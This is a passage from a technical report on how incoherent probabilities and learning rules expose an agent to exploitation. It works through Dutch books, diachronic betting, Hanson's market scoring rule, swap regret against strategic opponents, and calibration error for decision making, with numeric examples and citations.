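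Accepted statistical practice also has a rate of incoherence above zero. Suppose a statistician must decide whether a quantity is 0 or 1 from a single measurement, regards both mistakes as equally bad, and always uses the best test that wrongly rejects 0 only 5% of the time. If the measurement error has a standard deviation of 1, this test is the right choice for someone who initially gives 0 a probability of 0.76. If the standard deviation is 2, it is right for someone who gives 0 a probability of 0.67. The instrument's precision doesn't affect whether the quantity is 0, so the statistician has in effect adopted two probabilities for one statement. The gap is 0.091, and Schervish and colleagues calculate that an exploiter could take at most 0.091/1.091, or 8.3%, of the statistician's escrow. They concede that classical statisticians don't offer to gamble on their inferences, so this loss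 is hypothetical.

### Profit as a distance

The gross stake of a set of bets is the sum of the face values of all the tickets bought and sold. The most an exploiter can be sure of gaining per dollar of gross stake is the distance from the agent's probabilities to the nearest coherent ones, measured by the largest gap on any one statement. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026), a single-author preprint, gives a short proof and credits the result to older work.

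If the exploiter had to trade at the nearest coherent prices, no set of bets would guarantee a gain, so in at least one outcome the exploiter would break even or lose money. The agent's actual prices differ from these by at most d per $1 ticket. With a gross stake of $1, trading at the actual prices therefore improves the exploiter's result by at most d, so the exploiter gains no more than d in that outcome.

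To see why the exploiter can always get d, suppose it picks bets with a gross stake of $1 and an adversary picks the outcome. The adversary may pick at random, which amounts to choosing a coherent probability distribution. If the adversary had to announce its distribution before the exploiter bet, the exploiter would put the whole dollar on the statement where the agent's price was furthest from the announced probability, and would gain that gap on average. The adversary would therefore announce the distribution that makes the largest gap as small as possible. This is the nearest coherent one, so the exploiter would gain d.

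The minimax theorem shows that neither player in such a game gains by moving second. The exploiter must therefore have a set of bets that gains at least d on average against every distribution the adversary could choose. Those include the distributions that put all the probability on a single outcome, so the bets gain at least d in every outcome.

For the agent with 0.6 and 0.6, the nearest coherent probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5, and the gap of 0.1 matches the first entry in the table. If the rules limit each ticket to $1 instead of limiting the total, the sure loss equals the sum of the gaps, because an exploiter who knew the distribution would put a dollar on every statement. De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, prefer the per-ticket limit. A limit on the total makes the exploiter concentrate on the worst flaw, so an agent that gives probability zero to a certainty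 gets the same score whatever its other beliefs are.

Now take a race in which exactly one of 20 horses will win, and an agent that will pay 5.5 cents for a $1 ticket on any of them. All 20 tickets cost $1.10 and one of them pays $1, so the agent loses 10 cents for certain. The nearest coherent price is 5 cents a ticket. The largest gap is half a cent, and the loss of 10 cents on a gross stake of $20 is indeed half a cent per dollar. With the same gap of half a cent and different numbers of horses, the figures are:

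| Horses | Price of a $1 ticket | Sure loss on one ticket each | Loss per dollar of gross stake | Loss as a share of the money the agent pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.5 cents | 1 cent | 0.5 cents | 1% |
| 20 | 5.5 cents | 10 cents | 0.5 cents | 9.1% |
| 200 | 1 cent | $1 | 0.5 cents | 50% |

The total loss grows in proportion to the number of linked judgements, while the loss per dollar of gross stake stays the same. With n judgements, each off by ε in the same direction, an exploiter can take εn by trading one ticket of each kind. A loss of ε repeated over n decisions also totals εn, but here the whole loss can occur in one afternoon. The last column rises because the tickets get cheaper while the error stays the same size, so an agent that is short of cash should worry more about a half-cent error on a long shot than on an even bet.

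The errors have to point the same way, though. If the agent's prices for the 20 horses were each half a cent too high or too low at random, the errors would mostly cancel. The total would typically miss $1 by about 0.5 × √20, or 2.2 cents, which is the most an exploiter could take for certain with one ticket per horse. Someone who knew the fair price of every ticket could still gain 10 cents on average by selling the agent the overpriced tickets and buying the underpriced ones. With random errors, the sure loss therefore grows as ε√n, while the expected loss to a well-informed opponent grows as εn.

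An exploiter also has to find the right combination. Any 18 of the tickets at 5.5 cents cost 99 cents, which is perfectly coherent for 18 horses that might all lose. Only someone who puts together at least 19 of the prices can make a Dutch book. Dragonevskiy classes exploiters by how many statements they can combine at once. For a fixed number, a computer can check all the combinations reasonably fast, but checking whether a whole set of prices is coherent is NP-complete, meaning that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. A large set of beliefs can therefore be incoherent in ways that no practical exploiter would find. (A later section covers the values that researchers have measured for language models.)

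Inconsistency can also be measured by the revealed-preference indices that economists compute from people's purchases, or by how much accuracy it loses. The Brier score measures accuracy by adding up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and the truth (1 or 0), so lower is better. Assigning 0.6 to both an event and its complement scores 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52 whichever happens, while assigning 0.5 to each scores 0.50 and assigning 0.51 to each scores 0.5002. When the amount by which the two probabilities exceed 1 falls from 0.2 to 0.02, a bettor loses one-tenth as much money, but the loss of accuracy is only one-hundredth as large. Someone who cares about accuracy thus has less reason than a bettor to worry about small incoherences.

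### Doubt along a chain of inferences

Judgements are also linked when one follows from others. Patrick Suppes (1966) and Ernest Adams (1975) worked out how uncertainty carries over from premises to conclusions. The conclusion of a valid argument can be false only if at least one premise is false, so the probability that it is false is at most the sum of the probabilities that each premise is false. Ten premises at 99% each therefore guarantee the conclusion a probability of at least 90%, but with a hundred such premises the guaranteed minimum falls to zero.

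Dragonevskiy extends this rule from a perfectly coherent reasoner to one that can also be off by a small amount at each step. Suppose a chain starts from a statement with 1% doubt and has 20 steps, each of which uses one further premise with 1% doubt and adds an inconsistency of half a percentage point. The doubt about the final conclusion is then at most 1 + 20 × 1.5 = 31%, and 10 points of that come from the inconsistency. The inconsistency's contribution grows at most in proportion to the number of steps.

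An agent that doubts a conclusion more than its premises allow is open to a Dutch book. Suppose it gives 90% to each of two premises but only 70% to a conclusion that follows from them, when coherence requires at least 80%. The exploiter sells it a $1 ticket on each premise for 90 cents and buys a $1 ticket on the conclusion for 70 cents, which leaves the exploiter with $1.10. If both premises are true, the exploiter pays out $2 and collects $1. If at most one is true, the exploiter pays out at most $1 and may still collect $1. The exploiter keeps at least 10 cents in every case, which matches the 10-point gap between 70% and 80%.

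Dragonevskiy also claims that an agent too confident in a conclusion, given its premises, can be exploited. The additive rule doesn't support this, because it sets only a minimum for the agent's confidence in the conclusion. A conclusion can be true even if a premise is false, so an agent can coherently give 90% to each of two premises and 99% to the conclusion.

If a conclusion can be true only when every premise is, its probability can't exceed that of the least likely premise. For example, if the conclusion is that ten premises all hold, and each has a probability of 99%, any figure from 90% to 99% is coherent. If the premises are in fact independent, the right figure is 0.99 to the power 10, or 90.4%. An agent that says 99% would then lose an average of 8.6 cents on each ticket it bought for 99 cents that pays $1 if the conclusion is true. No one could make a Dutch book against it, because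 its probabilities are coherent and its mistake is about how the premises are related.

### Before and after an update

The bets discussed so far could all take place at the same moment. In a diachronic Dutch book, the exploiter places some bets before the agent updates on new information and some after. Coherence here requires the agent's current probability to equal the average of the probabilities it expects to have after the update. If the agent expects to be less confident after the update, on average, it already has a reason to be less confident now.

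Suppose an agent gives a 60% probability on Thursday to rain on Saturday. On Friday it will read a barometer, which it thinks is equally likely to be low or high, and will change its forecast to 70% if the reading is low or 30% if it is high. It should therefore expect its Friday forecast to average 50%, which is 0.10 below its current one. The exploiter uses this gap by making three trades, a method devised by the philosopher David Lewis. On Thursday the exploiter sells the agent a rain ticket and buys from it a promise to pay whatever the agent's price for such a ticket is on Friday. On Friday the exploiter buys a rain ticket back from the agent at that price.

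| Day | What the agent does | If the barometer is low | If the barometer is high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday | Buys a $1 ticket on rain | −60 cents | −60 cents |
| Thursday | Sells the promise to pay its own Friday price | +50 cents | +50 cents |
| Friday | Keeps the promise | −70 cents | −30 cents |
| Friday | Sells a $1 ticket on rain at its Friday price | +70 cents | +30 cents |
| Saturday | Collects on one ticket and pays on the other, if it rains | 0 | 0 |
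| | Total | −10 cents | −10 cents |

Larger tickets would again bring a larger loss. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) limits their size by requiring that the agent's wealth always cover the most it could owe on contracts it has sold, without counting possible payouts from contracts it holds. After the Friday trades, our agent has lost 10 cents for each $1 of ticket and could owe the full dollar, so it must start with at least $1.10 for each $1 of ticket. It therefore loses at most 0.10/1.10, or 9.1%, of its starting wealth. If it starts with $100, the largest ticket is $90.91 and the loss is $9.09.

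In general, let D be the total variation distance between the current predictions and the expected future ones, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. An exploiter can be certain of taking a fraction D/(1 + D) of the agent's wealth, and Reason and colleagues prove that no set of trades guarantees more. They argue that a sure loss L (as a fraction of wealth) can be at most D times the spread between the best and worst payoffs of the contracts traded before the update. The solvency rule keeps this spread to at most 1 − L, the wealth the agent has left. So L is at most D(1 − L), which rearranges to L ≤ D/(1 + D).

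The formula has the same form as the one for the statistician's tests, and the buyer of 20 horse tickets also lost 9.1%. In each case the agent loses D for every 1 + D it must have on hand.

The exploiter needs to know how the agent will update. De Bona and Staffel point out that nobody can make a diachronic Dutch book against an agent whose updating plans are unknown, or against one that plans to update correctly and then makes a mistake. Unpredictable errors therefore don't count towards D. The agent also has to know itself fairly well. It sells the promise for 50 cents because it correctly expects to say 50% on average, even though it says 60% today.

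Without an opponent, the degree of incoherence is a poor guide to how much harm it does. Reason and colleagues had statistical models choose which data to collect next, using two formulas that always agree for a coherent model. For eight approximate models, the formulas chose different data in 26% to 80% of decisions, and more incoherent models generally had more distorted scores for the options. But the harm from a changed choice was unrelated to the degree of incoherence and depended on how accurate the model was. For two models that were about equally incoherent, a disagreement raised prediction error roughly nine times as much for one as for the other.

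### The same gap, many times

Reason and colleagues analyse one update at a time and say only that the effects of incoherence may compound over longer horizons. The following calculation is this report's, not theirs. An agent that loses the fraction D/(1 + D) keeps 1/(1 + D) of its wealth. If the same gap recurs at every update, the agent never notices, and the exploiter takes the maximum each time, the agent has (1 + D)^−n of its initial wealth left after n updates. With D = 0.01, its wealth halves in about 70 updates. After 250 updates, or one per working day for a year, it has about 8% left.

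These figures assume very large bets. To lose the maximum with D = 0.01, the agent must take on tickets worth 99% of its wealth at every update, all on one question. An equally incoherent agent that never lets a ticket exceed a tenth of its wealth loses only 0.1% per update. If it limits each ticket to $100, it loses $1 per update, and its total loss grows in proportion to the number of updates, like that of the academic who pays the dean $20 a trade. Whether the loss compounds depends on how the agent sets its stakes, and the degree of incoherence determines only how fast the loss grows.

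### Whether learning removes incoherence

The arithmetic also assumes that the gap never changes, but learning might shrink or enlarge it. A coherent agent that learns B should set its probability of A to its prior probability of A and B together, divided by its prior probability of B. This rule, called conditionalization, can give conflicting answers when the agent's probabilities don't add up correctly.

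De Bona and Staffel imagine two people, Jane and Clara, who both assign probability 0.4 to "A and B", 0.4 to "B without A", 0.9 to B and 0.1 to not-B. The two parts of B add up to 0.8 instead of 0.9, so an exploiter who can trade tickets that pay $1 if a claim is true can take 10 cents from either of them. On learning B, Jane plans to give A a probability of 0.5, and Clara plans to give it 0.3. An exploiter who can also bet after the update still gets only 10 cents from Jane, but gets 23 cents from Clara.

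The nearest coherent probabilities explain the difference. The smallest repairs add the missing 0.1 to the two parts of B, in any proportion. "A and B" then gets between 0.4 and 0.5 of B's 0.9, so any plan to give A a probability between 4/9 and 5/9 after learning B fits one of the repairs and adds nothing to the sure loss. Clara's 0.3 fits none of them. De Bona and Staffel call a plan that adds nothing to the sure loss tolerant conditionalization, and they prove that an incoherent agent always has one. They present it as a mark of a good plan, not an obligation, since an agent that discovers which of its probabilities is wrong should correct it.

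Schervish and colleagues reached a similar result in their 1999 paper. Suppose an agent prices three events, exactly one of which will happen, at 30 cents each, for a total of 90 cents. It must then price a bet on the second event that is called off if the first occurs. The usual ratio gives 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, and any price between about 0.43 and 0.57 leaves the exploiter's best rate of profit unchanged. Schervish and colleagues show that the usual ratio always falls within this range when the prices add up to less than 1.

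An incoherent agent can make itself more exploitable by forming a new opinion, even if it follows the correct rule exactly. De Bona and Staffel describe someone like Jane who gives 0.9 to B and 0.2, not 0.1, to its negation. The ratio rule gives 0.4/0.9 = 4/9 for A given B, but adopting this figure as a conditional probability raises the sure loss from 10 cents to 14.4 cents. The 0.9 for B is the figure that doesn't fit with the others, and dividing by it carries the error into the conditional probability. A conditional probability of 0.5 would have kept the loss at 10 cents.

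In *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, Babic objects to ranking incoherent agents at all once they start to learn. He describes two people with beliefs about a coin that could have any bias. A coherent person's beliefs over the possible biases would total 1. The first person leans so heavily towards tails that their total is infinite, while the second person's total is π, which is closer to coherent. They toss the coin once and multiply their belief in each bias by the probability that bias gave to the result. The second person's total becomes 1.57 whichever way the coin lands. The first person's total stays infinite after tails, but after heads it becomes exactly 1, which is perfectly coherent. Heads therefore reverses the ranking, although neither person has done anything better or worse than the other.

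Babic argues against requiring both agents to rescale their beliefs to a total of 1 after each toss, because rescaling would erase the incoherence that the ranking is supposed to measure. Every agent with a finite total would come out perfectly coherent, however incoherent it had been, and only infinite totals could not be rescaled.

That is a problem for a theory of how rational people are, but good news for someone worried about losing money. Babic finds the argument that less incoherent agents lose less to Dutch books compelling, but sets it aside. If an agent's prices for the horses add up to $1.10 and it rescales them when it learns something, an exploiter can profit only from bets that include its earlier prices. The agent loses only once unless it keeps setting incoherent prices for new races.

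The same relief does not apply to an agent whose fault lies in how it learns. Reason and colleagues compared two statistical models that make identical predictions today, one that keeps its settings fixed and one that re-estimates them whenever new data arrive. They found no measurable incoherence in the fixed model and a small amount in the re-estimated one, so each new batch of data is another chance for the re-estimated model to be incoherent.

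## Agents that learn from their losses

An agent can also learn from the trades themselves. Suppose a bookmaker, like the agent in the first section, pays 51 cents for a $1 ticket on an event and 51 cents for one on its complement. The bookmaker loses 2 cents on each pair, so if those prices never change, a million pairs cost $20,000.

Now suppose that the bookmaker's prices move a little with every trade. The economist Robin Hanson devised a rule of this kind, the logarithmic market scoring rule, for prediction markets, in which people trade tickets on future events. A bookmaker who follows it can lose at most b × ln n on a question with n possible answers, where b is a sum of money that the bookmaker chooses in advance and ln is the natural logarithm. If b is $100 and there are two possible answers, the bookmaker can lose at most $69.31, no matter how many trades people make.

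### Why the loss stops growing

Chen and Vaughan (2010), in *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning*, explain how the rule works. The bookmaker posts a probability for each outcome, and these always add up to 1. A trader may replace them with any others. Once the outcome is known, the trader receives b × ln(new probability ÷ old probability), using the probabilities of the outcome that occurred. This is negative if the trader had lowered that probability. Here is a short market on rain with b = $100:

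| Trader | Changes the probability of rain | Receives if it rains | Receives if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | from 50% to 60% | $18.23 | −$22.31 |
| Ben | from 60% to 90% | $40.55 | −$138.63 |
| Cem | from 90% to 70% | −$25.13 | $109.86 |
| Total | from 50% to 70% | $33.65 | −$51.08 |

The totals depend only on the opening and closing probabilities, because the ones in between cancel out. In effect, each trader pays what the bookmaker owed the previous trader. The bookmaker loses the most when the closing probability is 100% for the outcome that occurs, and that loss is $100 × ln(1 ÷ 0.5), or $69.31.

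A trader who moves the price from 50% to 60% and back again neither gains nor loses money, whether or not it rains. The circle of trades that cost the academic money is therefore harmless here. The traders can't guarantee a joint profit either, since any change that raises the probability of rain lowers the probability of dry weather. The bookmaker loses money only if the traders were right about the weather.

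The rule also limits the damage from inconsistent prices. Suppose the bookmaker runs separate markets on rain and dry weather, each with b = $100 and an opening price of 51 cents. An exploiter sells tickets in both, and each sale lowers the price. After about four tickets in each market, both prices are 50 cents and no guaranteed profit remains. The exploiter has made an average of 1 cent a pair, or about 4 cents in total. The bookmaker with fixed prices had the same 2-cent gap but lost 2 cents on every pair, indefinitely. The guaranteed profit is roughly b times the square of the gap, so halving the gap cuts the loss to about a quarter.

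The cap applies to one question at a time, though. A bookmaker who opens a new market on the weather every morning can lose $69.31 every day, so the possible total loss grows in proportion to the number of days. A smaller b lowers the cap but makes each ticket move the price more. Moving the price from 50 to 60 cents takes about 40 tickets when b is $100, but only four when b is $10. *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* (2012) proves a general version of this trade-off. If two bookmakers have the same worst-case loss, neither can absorb more trade than the other for a given change in price at every price level.

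### Regret

The formula for these prices also appears in a standard learning algorithm. In Hanson's market, the price of a ticket is proportional to e^(q/b), where q is the number of tickets of that kind that traders hold. In the algorithm, a learner repeatedly chooses among several actions and picks each one with probability proportional to e^(−ηL), where L is the total the action would have lost so far and η sets how quickly the learner reacts. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) derives the b × ln n cap from the known guarantee for this algorithm. Chen and Vaughan do the reverse, turning any market of this type with a capped loss into a learning algorithm by treating each trade as evidence about which outcomes to favour.

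The guarantee is about the learner's regret, which is the total the best single action would have earned over all the rounds minus what the learner earned. A learner is called "no-regret" if its regret per round shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows.

Always choosing the action that has done best so far can leave a learner far behind the best fixed action. In an example from Hartline's survey article *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), two actions take turns paying 1 while the other pays 0, so the current leader always pays 0 in the next round. The learner earns 0 over T rounds, while sticking to either action would have earned about T/2. An opponent who can predict any learner's choices exactly can make each chosen action pay nothing, so the learner has to randomise.

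If the learner randomises suitably and payoffs are between 0 and 1, its total regret after T rounds is at most 2√(T × ln k), where k is the number of actions, even if an opponent sets the payoffs. The limit is higher if the learner sees only the payoff of the action it took. With 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, it rises from about 303 to about 1,260.

An agent that loses 2 cents on every decision loses $2,000 over 100,000 decisions. Suppose a learner in the same position has two actions, one of which avoids the leak, and must allow for payoffs of up to $1 per decision. Its regret over those 100,000 decisions is at most $527. The guarantee is weaker early on, because the limit on regret after T decisions, 2√(T × ln 2), doesn't fall below the agent's loss of $0.02 × T until T is about 7,000. For a leak of 0.2 cents, this takes about 700,000 decisions, because the time needed grows as 1/ε², where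 ε is the loss per decision. Learning from experience is therefore a slow way to find a small defect when the stakes of each decision are much larger than the defect.

The calculation also assumes that the agent can score every outcome on one scale. A bookmaker can use money, but the academic's preferences are circular, so they don't fit on any such scale. No contract is best for the academic in hindsight, so regret isn't defined.

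### Leading a learner on

An opponent can manipulate an agent that uses past payoffs to decide what to do next. To measure how much the opponent gains from this, we compare its earnings with what it could get from an agent that doesn't learn. The usual benchmark is the Stackelberg value, which is the most the opponent can earn per round if it announces its strategy and the other player chooses its best response. The announced strategy can be a set of probabilities over the opponent's actions.

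Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, use a game in which the opponent chooses Top or Bottom and the learner chooses Left, Middle or Right. In the version below, each cell gives the opponent's payoff and then the learner's, with 0.1 in place of a small positive number:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

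The opponent wants the learner to choose Right while the opponent plays Bottom. But if the opponent commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle, and the opponent loses 2 every round. If the opponent plays Bottom half the time or less, it earns at most 0 whatever the learner does. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

Now suppose the learner always chooses the action with the highest total so far, and the game lasts 1,000 rounds. The opponent plays Top for the first 500 rounds. The learner soon settles on Left, which reaches a total of 50, while Middle falls to −500 and Right stays at 0. Then the opponent switches to Bottom for the other 500 rounds. Left loses 1 per round, so after 50 rounds its total is 0 and the learner moves to Right. Middle would now give the learner 1 per round, but its total is −450, and it doesn't catch up with Right until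 the game ends. The learner therefore plays Right against Bottom for 450 rounds, and the opponent gets 2 × 450 = 900.

The learner has zero regret. It earned 50 on Left while the opponent played Top, lost 50 on Left afterwards and earned nothing on Right, for a total of 0. Playing only Middle or only Right for the whole game would also have earned 0, and playing only Left would have lost 450.

The learner's mistake shows up only if we look at the rounds in which it played Right. Had it played Middle in all of them, it would have earned 450 more. Swap regret, which measures this kind of mistake, is how much an agent would have gained by replacing each of its actions, wherever it used that action, with the best fixed substitute. In this game, the learner's regret is 0 and its swap regret is 450.

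This example uses a simplified learner, but Deng and colleagues prove that the trick works against any mean-based learner, meaning one that rarely chooses an action whose past total is well below the best action's. The exponential-weights algorithm described above is mean-based. Against any such learner, the opponent's total in this game is close to T, so it grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

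Still, the learner has only missed a gain, since it would also have earned 0 against an opponent that committed in advance. The trick can't work in a game where one side's gain is always the other's loss, such as betting for money. Deng and colleagues prove that an opponent in such a game earns no more than the Stackelberg value from any learner with no regret, apart from a term that grows more slowly than T. The same is true if the learner has only two actions, such as accepting and refusing an offer, because the only swap that isn't a move to a single fixed action is exchanging the two, and the gain from that is the sum of the gains from the two one-way replacements.

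### A ceiling on the opponent's earnings

An agent whose swap regret per round shrinks to zero is safe from such tricks in any game of this kind. Deng and colleagues prove that the opponent can earn at most VT + o(T) against it over T rounds, where V is the Stackelberg value and o(T) is a term that grows more slowly than T.

The proof groups the rounds by the learner's action. Over the rounds in which the learner played Right, the opponent played some mixture of its own actions. If Right was the best response to that mixture, the opponent averaged at most V in those rounds, because V is the most it could earn from any mixture to which the learner responds optimally. If Right wasn't the best response, the learner would have gained by swapping it for another action. Because the learner's swap regret is small, there can't be many such rounds unless the gain per round was tiny. The same reasoning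 applies to each of the learner's actions, and adding up the rounds gives the result.

An opponent could try to exploit the learner by keeping the learner's action just barely worse than the best one. Hartline shows that the amount an opponent can earn when the learner's response is within r of the best rises at most in proportion to r. The opponent's average payoff per round is therefore at most V + C × r, where r is the learner's swap regret per round and C is a constant that depends on the game.

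In the game above, C is 2. The opponent can play Bottom only slightly more than half the time if it wants to keep the learner on Right, and each extra unit of regret the learner tolerates gains the opponent 2 units. The learner's swap regret was 0.45 per round, so the opponent could gain at most 0.9 per round, or 900 over the game, which is exactly what it earned.

The computer scientists Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed that a learner can obtain low swap regret by running a separate copy of an ordinary learning algorithm for each of its actions. In Hartline's description, the copy assigned to Right learns only from rounds in which the learner played Right, and it recommends what to play instead. The learner sets its probabilities so that it is as likely to consult each copy as to play that copy's action.

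In the example, the copy assigned to Right would have had no data from the 500 rounds of Top. Once the learner began playing Right, the copy would have received payoffs of 1 for Middle and 0 for Right, and would have moved the learner towards Middle. With k actions, the total swap regret is at most about 2√(T × k × ln k).

Even so, the opponent can always earn nearly V per round from a no-regret learner by playing its Stackelberg strategy every round and waiting for the learner to respond. If V is large, the opponent's earnings grow in proportion to T, but they would also do so against a perfectly rational responder.

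Low swap regret makes a learner harder to exploit, but it has drawbacks. In *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023) show that when both players have low swap regret, at least one would do substantially better by committing to its own Stackelberg strategy in almost every game that lacks a pure Nash equilibrium (a pair of fixed actions that neither player would want to change alone). They also give a game in which an opponent that doesn't know the learner's payoffs can quickly find its best strategy against a learner with low swap regret, but needs a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of actions against a mean-based one.

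### Swap regret is also necessary

An agent with high swap regret can't be safe from exploitation in every game. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) shows that if a learning algorithm suffers swap regret R over some sequence of T rounds, there is a game in which an opponent earns R/2 more than T times the Stackelberg value.

The game is built from the sequence, with each of the opponent's actions giving the learner's actions the payoffs they had in one round. The opponent's payoff is half of what the learner would gain in that round by making the best swap. If the opponent plays its actions in order, the learner sees the same payoffs as before, makes the same mistakes and gives the opponent R/2.

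The opponent's payoff is half of what the learner could gain by swapping actions. If the opponent had to announce a fixed mixture of its own actions, the learner would choose its best response, no swap could improve on that, and the opponent would earn nothing. The Stackelberg value is therefore at most 0, and the whole R/2 comes from the learner's failure to respond well over time. If the learner has three actions, eight are enough for the opponent, so it doesn't need a separate one for every round.

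If an agent's swap regret is always ε per decision, then over T decisions some opponent in some game can earn at least εT/2 more than the Stackelberg value. No opponent in a given game can earn more than CεT above that value, where C is a constant for that game. So the opponent's extra gain from a small, constant swap regret can grow in proportion to the number of decisions. However, the lower bound applies to a game built around the agent's particular mistakes, which the agent may never play. Like Gustafsson's money pumps, the result shows what a suitable opponent could do, but not how likely the agent is to meet one.

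The theorems also cover only games in which both players choose once per round, at the same time. Mansour and colleagues show that low swap regret doesn't offer the same protection when the learner has private information that varies from round to round, such as how much it wants an item the opponent is selling, even if swap regret is low for each piece of information separately. They define a stronger condition that is sufficient, and leave open whether it is necessary. According to Hartline, games in which players move several times within a round also need stronger conditions. The money pumps with foresight described earlier are such games.

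### When a cent of regret is worth a dollar

The constant C can be very large. Hartline gives a game in which the opponent chooses Up or Down and the learner chooses Left or Right. If the small payoff in his example is 1 cent, the opponent's payoff and then the learner's are:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | $1, $0 | $0, $0.01 |
| Down | $0, $0 | $0, $0 |

The opponent wants to play Up while the learner plays Left. A learner that responds optimally plays Right whenever the opponent plays Up with any positive probability, because Right pays a cent and Left pays nothing. The Stackelberg value is therefore $0.

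Now suppose the learner ignores differences of half a cent or less. The opponent plays Up half the time, which makes Left worse than Right by exactly half a cent on average. The learner stays on Left, and the opponent earns 50 cents a round. For any swap regret r up to 1 cent, the opponent earns 100r a round, so C is 100. If the learner ignores differences of up to a full cent, the opponent earns $1 a round. Over 10,000 rounds, the learner gives up $100 and the opponent gains $10,000.

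This is why a learner's swap regret can be falling toward zero while the opponent's earnings stay high for a long time. Suppose the learner has two actions and uses an algorithm designed for payoffs of up to $1. The algorithm guarantees swap regret of at most about $2.35 ÷ √T per round after T rounds, and this limit stays above 1 cent for about 55,000 rounds. Until then, the guarantee allows the learner to play Left every time. To ensure the opponent averages no more than 10 cents a round, the learner needs swap regret of at most 0.1 cents, which the algorithm guarantees only after about 5.5 million rounds. If Right paid $1 instead of 1 cent, about 550 rounds would be enough.

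These figures are worst-case limits, and a learner may do much better. One that knew in advance that it could never gain more than a cent would adjust its algorithm to that scale and need only about 550 rounds. But a learner that uses the same algorithm for large and small decisions doesn't know this, and the small decisions may matter a great deal to somebody else.

Whether this counts as exploitation depends on whose money is considered. The learner's own loss never exceeds its swap regret, which is at most a cent a round. But that loss is a poor guide to how much the outcome matters if the agent acts for somebody who also cares about the opponent's gains, such as a company whose automated purchasing agent always picks one supplier over an equally good one that is a cent cheaper.

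### Acting on forecasts

An agent can forecast what will happen and choose the action that would be best if the forecast were right, instead of learning directly which actions work best. The manipulated learner in the first game was in effect doing this badly, acting as though the opponent's average past play were a forecast. While it was playing Right, its implicit probability for Bottom rose from 9% to 50%, but the opponent was playing Bottom every time.

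Perfect calibration would have prevented this. The economists Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1997 that forecasts are perfectly calibrated if and only if nobody who trusts and acts on them has any swap regret, whatever decision they face. Coherence does not give the same protection. The forecaster in the first section who gave 52% to an even chance was coherent, but anyone who bought tickets at 51 cents on that advice would have done better not to buy them.

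For imperfect forecasts, we need to know how much someone can lose from a given calibration error. The usual measure of this error, expected calibration error, is the average gap between the forecast probability and how often the event happens when that probability is forecast. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, consider a forecaster who gives a 40% chance of rain on half the days, when it rains 20% of the time, and 60% on the other half, when it rains 80% of the time. The expected calibration error is 0.2, but someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is at least 50% loses nothing by trusting these forecasts, because correcting them wouldn't change any decision.

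Other decisions do suffer. Suppose that somebody can buy a ticket for 30 cents that pays $1 if it rains, and buys it whenever the forecast is above 30%. On the 40% days the ticket is worth only 20 cents, so this person loses an average of 10 cents on half the days, or 5 cents a day overall. (The next section covers the betting losses of miscalibrated agents in more detail.)

Hu and Wu define the calibration decision loss as the most that anyone could gain per decision from having the forecasts corrected, in any decision problem with payoffs between 0 and 1. They show that it is at least the square of the expected calibration error and at most twice that error. For a forecaster with an error of 0.01, the loss in the worst decision problem is therefore between 0.0001 and 0.02 per decision. Over 10,000 decisions with $1 at stake in each, the total loss is between $1 and $200. Losses of roughly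 either size can occur, so calibration error alone leaves the total uncertain by a factor of up to 200.

The swap regret of someone who acts on forecasts is never more than this decision loss. *Calibrated Stackelberg Games* (2023) uses a similar bound for games in which one player responds to forecasts of what the other will do. In the game with Top and Bottom, a learner that forecasts the chance of Bottom with a calibration error of 0.01 has a swap regret of at most 0.04 per round, because its payoffs span a range of 2. The opponent can then earn at most 0.08 per round, or 80 over 1,000 rounds, compared with the 900 it took from the learner that followed past totals.

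Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who randomises can keep the average calibration error shrinking even if an opponent picks the outcomes. If the forecaster is predictable, the opponent can keep it dry whenever the forecast chance of rain is above 50% and make it rain otherwise, so the average error never falls below 0.5. *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents* (2024) points out that the best known calibration methods had a total error growing as T^(2/3) over T forecasts, although learners who concentrate on a single decision problem can keep swap regret down to about √T. Hu and Wu closed most of this gap with a forecasting method that keeps the total decision loss to about √T × log T for every decision problem at once, without knowing what any of the problems are.

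It is hard to check that a forecaster's decision loss is small, because the loss measured on a finite record can be large even when the true loss is zero. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives a slightly different probability, between one third and two thirds, on each occasion. Since each forecast appears only once, someone with hindsight could replace each one with what actually happened, so the measured loss is at least 1/9 per decision however long the record is.

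One remedy is for decision makers to round forecasts before acting on them, so that each group of similar forecasts has enough outcomes to judge. With a simple version of this, the measurement error shrinks as T^(−1/3), where T is the number of forecasts, so measuring ten times as precisely takes a thousand times as many forecasts. Bairaktari and colleagues propose a measure that blurs the edges of the groups and has an error close to the smallest possible. A small calibration error can therefore cost money for a long time before anyone can confirm it exists.

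### Prices for every mathematical claim

Hanson's bookmaker handles one question with a fixed list of answers. An agent that reasons about the world has to assign probabilities to endless questions, many of them related in ways it hasn't worked out. To be perfectly coherent, it would have to be as sure of a true claim about the 87,653rd digit of π as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, and, as the first section noted, no real agent manages that.

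Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues propose a weaker standard in *Logical Induction* (2016). They treat an agent's probability for each mathematical statement as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. The agent revises its prices every day while a slow process proves more and more theorems. The agent meets their criterion if no trader can make unlimited profits from it over time while risking only a limited amount. The criterion considers only traders whose strategies a computer can carry out in a reasonable time (technically, polynomial time). They call such an agent a logical inductor and describe an algorithm that produces one.

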